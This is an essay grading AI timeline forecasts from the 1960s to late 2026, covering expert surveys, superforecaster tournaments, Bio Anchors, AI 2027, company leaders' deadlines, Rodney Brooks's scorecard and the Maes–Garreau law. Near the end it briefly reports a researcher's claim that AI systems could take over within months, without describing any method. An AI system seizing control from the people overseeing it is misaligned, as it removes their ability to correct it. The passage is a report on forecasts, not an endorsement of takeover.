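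Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did better than either side. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that search by rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells, barring a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. He was right about the networks, which became dominant only in the 2010s. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need machines in which many components share each function. Modern neural networks work much like that, although they run on digital chips. He put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future" but gave no date, so nobody can score that forecast.

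A few forecasts were too late. When Armstrong first published the data behind the 2012 paper, in *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012), a reader commented that computers would probably master the board game Go by around 2030. A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, so the forecast had a signed error of about +14 years.

### How much hype was there?

Muehlhauser argues that the AI field promised human-level machines in only one period, from about 1956 to 1973, despite its reputation for doing so repeatedly. A large collection of AI forecasts includes only three dates published between 1971 and 1992 for anything like human-level AI. Moravec made two of these forecasts, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power.

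The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. By 1986, one was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion to warn colleagues that expectations had risen too high.

Even in the 1950s and 1960s, most AI publications didn't predict how fast the field would advance. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about its pace. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military value on their own before 1980. He added that the period of partnership between people and computers might last 10 years or 500.

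Some early expectations, however, were too optimistic. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, had aimed to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy gave his more cautious estimate of "five to 500 years" in 1977 at the earliest, after that goal had been missed. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, more than a quarter expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years.

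Muehlhauser's argument therefore counts against the idea that AI researchers have wrongly predicted imminent human-level AI every decade, but it does not vindicate the forecasts of the 1960s. An outsider at the time would mainly have heard the optimists. Muehlhauser guesses that 15 hours of reading and talking to people like Simon and Minsky might have persuaded an outsider that the optimists were right, but that 40 hours would probably have led to views closer to Shannon's. He admits that he is guessing with hindsight.

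### The 95 predictions

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid two researchers to search the literature for statements about AI's future. They found 257, of which 95 predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts' answers. If a prediction was for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

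The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, notes that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" some 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that current forecasts probably suffered from the same faults as the failed ones. They had expected this, because people forecast best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters almost never do.

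The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, so they counted forecasters who relied on expert intuition as experts and those who offered a model or an argument as non-experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the error in a post with the same title and noted that Grace had found it only because the data were public.

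Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, and AI Impacts calculated median dates for those made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
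| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' medians differ a lot, although the last two come from only six people each. Researchers who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers. This difference removes the evidence that expertise didn't matter, though it doesn't show which group was right.

The sample has other weaknesses. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that counted as one prediction, and statements that weren't about general AI, then added some missing forecasts, leaving 65 predictions. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's method, so these changes did not affect the overall results much. But Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and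 2012.

The dataset also leaves out the most extreme early sceptics. People who doubted AI before the 1990s tended to call it impossible, so they gave no date for Armstrong to plot. This is partly why no prediction in the dataset from that period had a horizon of more than 50 years.

### What a constant horizon would prove

The claim that AI is always 20 years away is true only if horizons, the number of years from a prediction to the predicted arrival of AI, have stayed the same over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a prediction and its horizon, so the date accounts for less than 2% of the variation in horizons. If all the forecasters had predicted the same year, their horizons would have shrunk by a year every year, and the correlation would have been −1.

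Most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, however, so the figure is weak evidence about longer trends. All six made before 1980 had horizons below the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would have been about 1.6% (one half to the sixth power). But the 1972 survey, which had ten times as many respondents, suggests that early forecasters were not more optimistic, because its median was later than those of most surveys since 2005.

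Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, because predictions with short horizons fail sooner. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. By the end of 2010, all three 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions have shorter horizons on average than the full set, even though forecasting habits haven't changed. If the two sets have the same horizons, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then habits probably did change. AI Impacts therefore compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found similar horizons, which is sounder evidence that the horizon stayed constant.

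A constant horizon suggests that forecasters were not closing in on a date as evidence came in, but it does not show that they chose dates to suit themselves. If AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, given that it had not arrived already, the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving would always be about 20 years away. Someone who gave that estimate in 1960 and again in 2010 would have been right both times. Fifty years without AI would have been only mildly surprising, with a probability of about 18%.

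Real forecasters don't know the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving. Decades of failure should make them lower their estimate and push their dates back, while progress should bring the dates forward. A constant horizon could mean that these two effects cancelled out, or that forecasters ignored both. The correlation doesn't show which happened, or that the next forecast will fail. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "20 years" made in 1990 will have been wrong, but the same forecast made in 2010 will have been right.

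*Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) found weak evidence that forecasters habitually place human-level AI about 20 years away. It suggested that early dates more likely reflected who became an expert and who chose to publish. Surveys, which also reach people without a striking prediction to publicize, gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar groups. Forecasters' ages had almost no relation to how far away they placed human-level AI.

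### Machine intelligence and ageing in 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) covered both technologies. It used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had developed for combining expert opinion. The experts answered four questionnaires separately. Between rounds they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, in six panels. The automation panel estimated a date for machine intelligence and the science panel estimated one for control of ageing, so the two sets of answers come mostly from different people.

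| Question | Panel | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 |
| Chemical control of ageing that extends life by 50 years | Science | 2020 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | Automation | 2010 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 |

Both headline forecasts were too early. AI systems probably reached the IQ standard in about 2025, 35 years after the median date. The ageing forecast was for 2020, and no treatment yet comes near adding 50 years. The experts did put the two in the right order. The two panels' medians were only ten years apart on the one question in the table that both answered, so the 30-year gap between the machine intelligence and ageing forecasts is probably due more to differences between the questions than to one panel being much more hopeful.

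The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Gordon and Helmer had first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". When they asked about an IQ test instead, the median answer was 1995, and it moved to 1990 after they explained that the machine only had to answer printed questions.

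By the last round, the experts had converged on a period that was entirely too early, with the middle half of their answers running from 1984 to 2000. That 16-year range was unusually narrow, since ranges in the study were typically about as wide as the number of years until the median date, which here was 26.

The study was optimistic about more than AI and ageing. Its picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the moon and automatic translating machines. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) says that many of the predictions came true and mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives. But American regulators had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, four years before the study appeared. A list of successes also can't show how often the experts were right without a count of their failures.

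### What looks different in late 2026

Later progress in AI does not make the expired forecasts correct. Simon's twenty-year deadline passed in 1980. But his list of work that people would keep has proved more accurate than his date, because machines took over much desk work before they could operate in rough physical surroundings.

Assessments of forecasts from the 2000s and early 2010s have changed the most. Someone who predicted in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away expected it between 2026 and 2035. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to distrust such dates, because they resembled earlier failed predictions. These dates are now plausible, and some could prove too late. Vinge's range, which ends in 2030, also looks much less eccentric than it did in 2012.

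The sceptics' claims of impossibility have fared worst. Armstrong and Sotala warned only that the timing of breakthroughs that depend on new insight is very hard to predict, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. They objected to forecasts based only on computing power because AI might need new insights.

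## How have AI forecasts made since 2016 fared?

Nearly all the AI forecasts from before 2016 that can be scored predicted advances too early. Most forecasts of AI's abilities made since then have put them too late, some by decades. The main exception is company leaders' deadlines for changes in coding and jobs, several of which passed before the promised change came. Forecasts of human-level AI cannot be judged yet.

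### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They estimated the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Grace asked the same questions in 2022, and about 740 researchers (17%) replied.

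The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded both surveys in 2023. The 2016 medians looked excellent. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. (Two of the six that came sooner than expected appear as unachieved in Alexander's table for the second survey, so the balance may have been less even.)

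The 2022 medians were much worse. All nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 came before their median dates, and eight came so early that they fell outside the 90% range. Some had been reached before the survey took place. A program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, for example, but the researchers expected that level of play in 2027. Questions like that may have confused people, but the researchers also put five other milestones four to ten years away, and ChatGPT reached those about three months after the survey closed.

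One explanation is that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date of the survey. In the first survey, 15 of the 32 medians fell on 2026, exactly ten years ahead, and in the second, 16 fell on 2027, five years ahead. The median milestone date moved three years later between surveys held six years apart. This habit would have produced good scores in 2016, when many milestones were five to ten years off, and bad ones in 2022, when some were only months away. The researchers also weren't very good at predicting the order of the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI managed.

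Experts' dates for human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 Grace asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median answer was 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers are 77 years apart, so either date quoted alone reflects the wording as much as what experts think.

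The first survey's score has changed since 2023 because AI has reached one of the survey's most distant milestones. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they revised this to 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026, so the signed errors are about +40 and +11 years.

Another milestone was to play a randomly chosen game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. The median forecast was 2026 in the first survey and 2032 in the second. The nearest public test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On this evidence,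 the first survey's median looks about right and the second's looks too late.

### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists predicted developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. Four of the questions with known outcomes were about AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

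| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, superforecasters scored about 0.95 for their forecasts of this result and specialists about 0.84. The specialists did better, but both groups were badly wrong.

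Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so this doesn't show that specialists are better forecasters in general. Climate specialists had also expected faster progress than superforecasters, but this made their forecasts less accurate, whereas it made the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate. Climate specialists predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

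Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks, so the AI scores give little help in judging whose forecasts of distant dates to trust.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which has also underestimated AI progress. Todd, a member, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast a lower score. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only about a quarter of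 superforecasters expected 60% or more on its hard problems by 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a midpoint between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread gains on tests where AI still scored low. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the share of problems solved. A forecaster who treats the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect about two more the next year.

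Even forecasts for the next few months have been low. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with a starting point of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

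Superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses. In the same survey they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, although in 2022 they had been the more sceptical group.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI timelines, collected predictions for 2025 in an open survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who choose to fill in such a survey probably follow AI closely, which may have made their forecasts more accurate on benchmarks but less accurate on public opinion.

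AI systems now compete directly with human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system had overtaken superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. This is a fair objection to the word "parity", but it doesn't contradict how much the AI systems have improved.

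### The forecasts for mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

| Forecaster | Forecast for a Millennium problem or similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
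| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | About 28 years too late |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | Happened 14 years before that date |
| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | 7% chance by December 2027 | Happened |
| Aidan McLaughlin, 2024 | 60% chance in 2025 | At least eight months too early |

Todd gives the figures for the researchers and for his own forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the 60% estimate. The panel's question was easier, since AI only had to give substantial help. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. That forecast is still open because the question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

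Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, did much better. In July 2025 he thought it likely that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called this "pure fantasy". If the Millennium solution is the test, Schmidt's forecast was about two months too early.

### Bio Anchors

The most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It is known as Bio Anchors because it used biology to estimate how much computing power AI would need. The report is useful here because its inputs can be scored, even though the date it forecast can't.

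Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and from that how much it would take to train a comparable AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the right comparison, so Cotra averaged several. One used the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, and others assumed that the AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Cotra then reduced the requirement each year to account for researchers finding more efficient methods (algorithmic progress), and estimated how fast computation would get cheaper and how much more companies would spend on it. In the model, AI arrives when a company can afford the computation needed to train it. The median date was in the early 2050s.

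A simplified version shows why growth rates matter so much. If the requirement is R times the computation used in 2020, and effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor of g each year, then

years to wait = log R / log g

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, so R is 10¹². Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, expected g to be about 3.6. At that rate, the wait from 2020 is 21.6 years and ends in about 2042, close to the 2043 that Davidson's fuller model produced. With figures from the research group Epoch AI, g is 10.7, and the wait is 11.7 years and ends in about 2032. John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

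| Input | Assumed growth per year | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Both inputs were too low, but the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Correcting that estimate alone would move the date in the simplified version to 2033. The forecasts of spending and prices were close, which is impressive because they were made in 2020, before the boom in data centres. Part of the remaining error came from not accounting for companies running each training job for longer.

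Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast with the least research behind it. The main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. This meant that efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. Cotra used a lower rate because nobody could directly improve a human-level AI that did not exist yet. The rate should have been raised instead, but the larger fault was in the source. Later research found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. The simplified version of the forecast would still have given a date of about 2038 with the full rate of 1.7.

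Most critics attacked the biological comparisons, but these mattered little. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and the most plausible one on its own gives almost the same date. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made more accurate criticisms. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than the model assumed. He also objected that the model treated its most important inputs as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Partly as a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

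One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used the right number for algorithmic progress, social pressure to reach a respectable date might have led to changes elsewhere in the model. The blog's author replied that there was only one usable study of algorithmic progress at the time, so Cotra had little freedom in choosing that number. The reader answered that Cotra's later revision to 2040 included about five other changes, so the model could easily have produced earlier dates. Neither can prove what Cotra would have done, but the missing data is enough to explain most of the error.

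On his blog, Scott Alexander judged the headline date to be "twenty years too late", but he was comparing it with newer forecasts. He also helped to write a scenario with much earlier dates. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so only the forecast's inputs have been shown to be wrong.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary leading company month by month from 2025 until AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. That scenario was too slow in at least one respect. It had AI playing the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

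The title of AI 2027 gives the single year its forecasters thought most likely. Their medians were somewhat later because their distributions had a long tail of later dates. Scoring 2027 as a median would be unfair to them, but they chose the title. Readers often take it as the central estimate, and many never learned about the tail.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), in which the forecasters graded their own work, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a change that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the 65% figure to 75%. The result also depends on the weighting, since a plain average over individual predictions already gave 75% in February, though the graders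 consider that a worse measure.

Revenue was the clearest exception. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion. People who thought the scenario absurdly aggressive in 2025 were further from the truth about revenue than the scenario was.

The forecasters' own dates have changed a good deal. jessicata, a blogger who collects and grades AI predictions every year, recorded that Eli Lifland's model in 2025 gave March 2032 for the superhuman AI researcher. By November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues all expected it in 2027. Some of the movement came from new data and some from judgement. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace software engineers from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him,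 according to the AI Futures Project. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that ability, or whether any finite one does. They also began to use company revenue and measured speed-ups in coding.

The forecast jumped to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which would put actual progress five months ahead of their scenario. That fits poorly with the 75% pace on other measures, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times. If the overall speedup were 1.3 times, the speedup due to AI would be only about 1.2 times. The 2027 forecast depends so heavily on this estimate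 that it could easily change again.

### Company leaders' deadlines

Leaders of AI companies have named shorter deadlines than anyone else, often for changes in how people work.

| Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Wrong |
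| Elon Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2025: AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Open, with weeks left |
| Anthropic, 2025: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was a researcher, not a company head. The verdicts on the expired forecasts come from AI Forecast Ledger. jessicata agrees with its verdict on Amodei and calls Musk's claim for 2025 "mostly false", because AI was already far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

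Amodei's forecast is harder to judge than it looks in the table. A script can produce endless lines of worthless code, so jessicata tried to count something closer to the code that large technology companies adopt, and judged AI's share to be under 90%. One commenter pointed out that Amodei had been discussing jobs, and probably meant economically useful code. AI's share also depends on how quickly firms changed their habits, so a share under 90% doesn't show that AI was unable to write that much.

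jessicata found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, while Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it over much the same period. They were looking at different forecasts. jessicata picked out striking public statements, and people who make those tend to expect a great deal soon, as the post acknowledges. Todd mostly used numerical forecasts from panels, on tests and revenue. An outsider who reads the news will hear more of the first kind.

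The difference between what AI can do and how widely it is used explains some of the rest. In 2025 most of the expert panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of the year. The real figure was 5.7%, but that covers AI helping people with their work, not agents replacing staff. Most forecasters also correctly expected little visible effect on employment or national income by 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to introduce some products city by city and meet new regulations each time.

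### Brooks's sceptical scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks focuses mainly on deployment. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050 (Brooks, 2019). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that he had done well but had been "a little too optimistic".

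He has a strong case on machines in the physical world. He said driverless taxis would not serve ten large American cities before 2025. Waymo, Google's sister company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He said electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2025 of a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, and by summer 2026 he still had not seen a plausible one.

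The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been much more hopeful about robots. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to prove publishable theorems about 45 years after that. In January 2026 Brooks still found the grasping in robot makers' videos painfully slow. Soon afterwards, AI began proving theorems by the hundred.

Brooks's scoring rules favour him, however. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, so it counts as accurate even if the event comes thirty years late or never happens. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also settled seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 in the summer of 2026, before their dates had passed. He conceded one, that tourists would be making regular suborbital flights by 2026, and counted the other six, all "no earlier than" predictions, as correct. Most of these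 calls look safe, but few people would accept such early scoring from a company leader.

The definitions have also changed. Brooks originally defined driverless taxis as having no human control at all, and Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff. In 2026 he relaxed this rule for his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 cities before 2028, which made that prediction more likely to fail. He had also predicted that no driverless taxi would let riders in a major city choose where to start and end a trip before 2032. Under the relaxed rule, Waymo's service in San Francisco had probably proved him wrong by 2025, which would make his date about seven years too late.

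Brooks's record on AI software is weaker than his summary suggests. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success. His timing was excellent, but language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as built from the same kind of network with many more layers. Companies achieved the breakthrough by scaling up the method he had expected the field to move past.

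Marcus has a similar record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. jessicata independently confirms one of them, that no single AI system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks that year. Short-term predictions that AI will not achieve a broad, reliable ability have done well, but his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was proved wrong within about fourteen months.

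### Forecasts still open

The most important forecasts have not yet come due, and they differ more than ever. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's estimate, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Marcus says there will be no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027.

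The expert panel's date of 2050 is later than it sounds. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. Together these imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, so the date with truly even odds is around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

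Some of these disagreements will be settled soon. Specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The forecast by Lifland and his colleagues can be checked sooner. It will have been too early if AI companies still prefer their human researchers to their AI ones at the end of 2027, even if the predicted AI arrives in spring 2028.

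## Does hoping for a technology make people forecast it too soon?

Hope distorts some forecasts. Sports fans asked to name a winner pick their own team too often, even when they earn money for being right. The effect is much weaker when people in experiments state probabilities, and nobody has measured how much hope shifts forecasts of events decades away. Forecast dates can also be early because of who joins a field, who speaks in public and who gets paid, even if hope distorts nobody's judgement.

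### Four explanations for an early date

Suppose enthusiasts expect a technology to arrive in 2040, while the average well-informed person expects it in 2060. The enthusiasts may be right. If they are wrong, the most obvious explanation is *motivated optimism*, which means thinking an outcome is more likely or closer because one wants it.

A *selection effect* could produce the same gap without biasing anyone's judgement. If a hundred equally well-informed people give estimates spread evenly from 2030 to 2090, their average is 2060. But if only those who say 2050 or earlier think the field is worth joining, the average among its members will be 2040.

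Public attention adds a second selection effect, because bold claims make better headlines and someone who thinks the technology is at least a century away has little reason to write a book about it. Money is another possible cause, since an early date can attract investors or donors. That incentive may change what forecasters believe or only what they say.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
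|---|---|
| Wishing bends judgement | The same person gives earlier dates when they want the technology more, even in private |
| Optimists join the field | Members already expected early dates before they joined |
| Attention selects bold claims | Public statements give earlier dates than anonymous surveys of similar people |
| Money rewards early dates | Forecasters change their dates when they gain or lose a financial stake |

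Evidence this good is rare. Most studies compare different people at a single moment, so something other than hope could explain why their forecasts differ. People inside a field may know more than outsiders. They may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, which is known as the *planning fallacy*.

### The Maes–Garreau law

The best-known claim about wishful dates concerns *mind uploading*, copying a person's mind into a computer so that they escape death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some colleagues expected this to become possible shortly before they were likely to die. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and compared each predicted date with the year that person would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, describing the talk later in a book, wrote that the years matched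 for all of them.

In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly reports that Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people were on the list or how close the matches were. Kelly collected new predictions, this time of the *singularity*, the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. About half of the forecasters expected it to happen before they died.

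Kelly then proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology are for dates within their own lifetimes. His own data barely support it, since just half of the predictions fit, even assuming that everyone would live to 100. He also suggested a cause other than hope, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death.

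Kelly's version is weaker than Maes's observation that the dates fell just before death, and it could often hold by accident. In the collection of AI forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala used, the median prediction was 30 years ahead, so anyone under 50 who gave that answer and expected to live to 80 would satisfy Kelly's version.

Even the weaker version of the law failed for AI. Sotala tested it on 65 of those predictions, assuming a lifespan of 80 years. The forecaster would live to see human-level AI in 31 cases but not in the other 34. When Sotala kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 out of 46 fell within the forecaster's lifetime.

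Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version by comparing 55 predictions with the forecasters' expected dates of death. They found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death and concluded that the law was false. But if the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly from 40 years before to 40 years after, about one in eight predictions would fall in that ten-year window by chance. The actual share was well above that, so forecasters may still have a mild tendency to predict dates near their own deaths.

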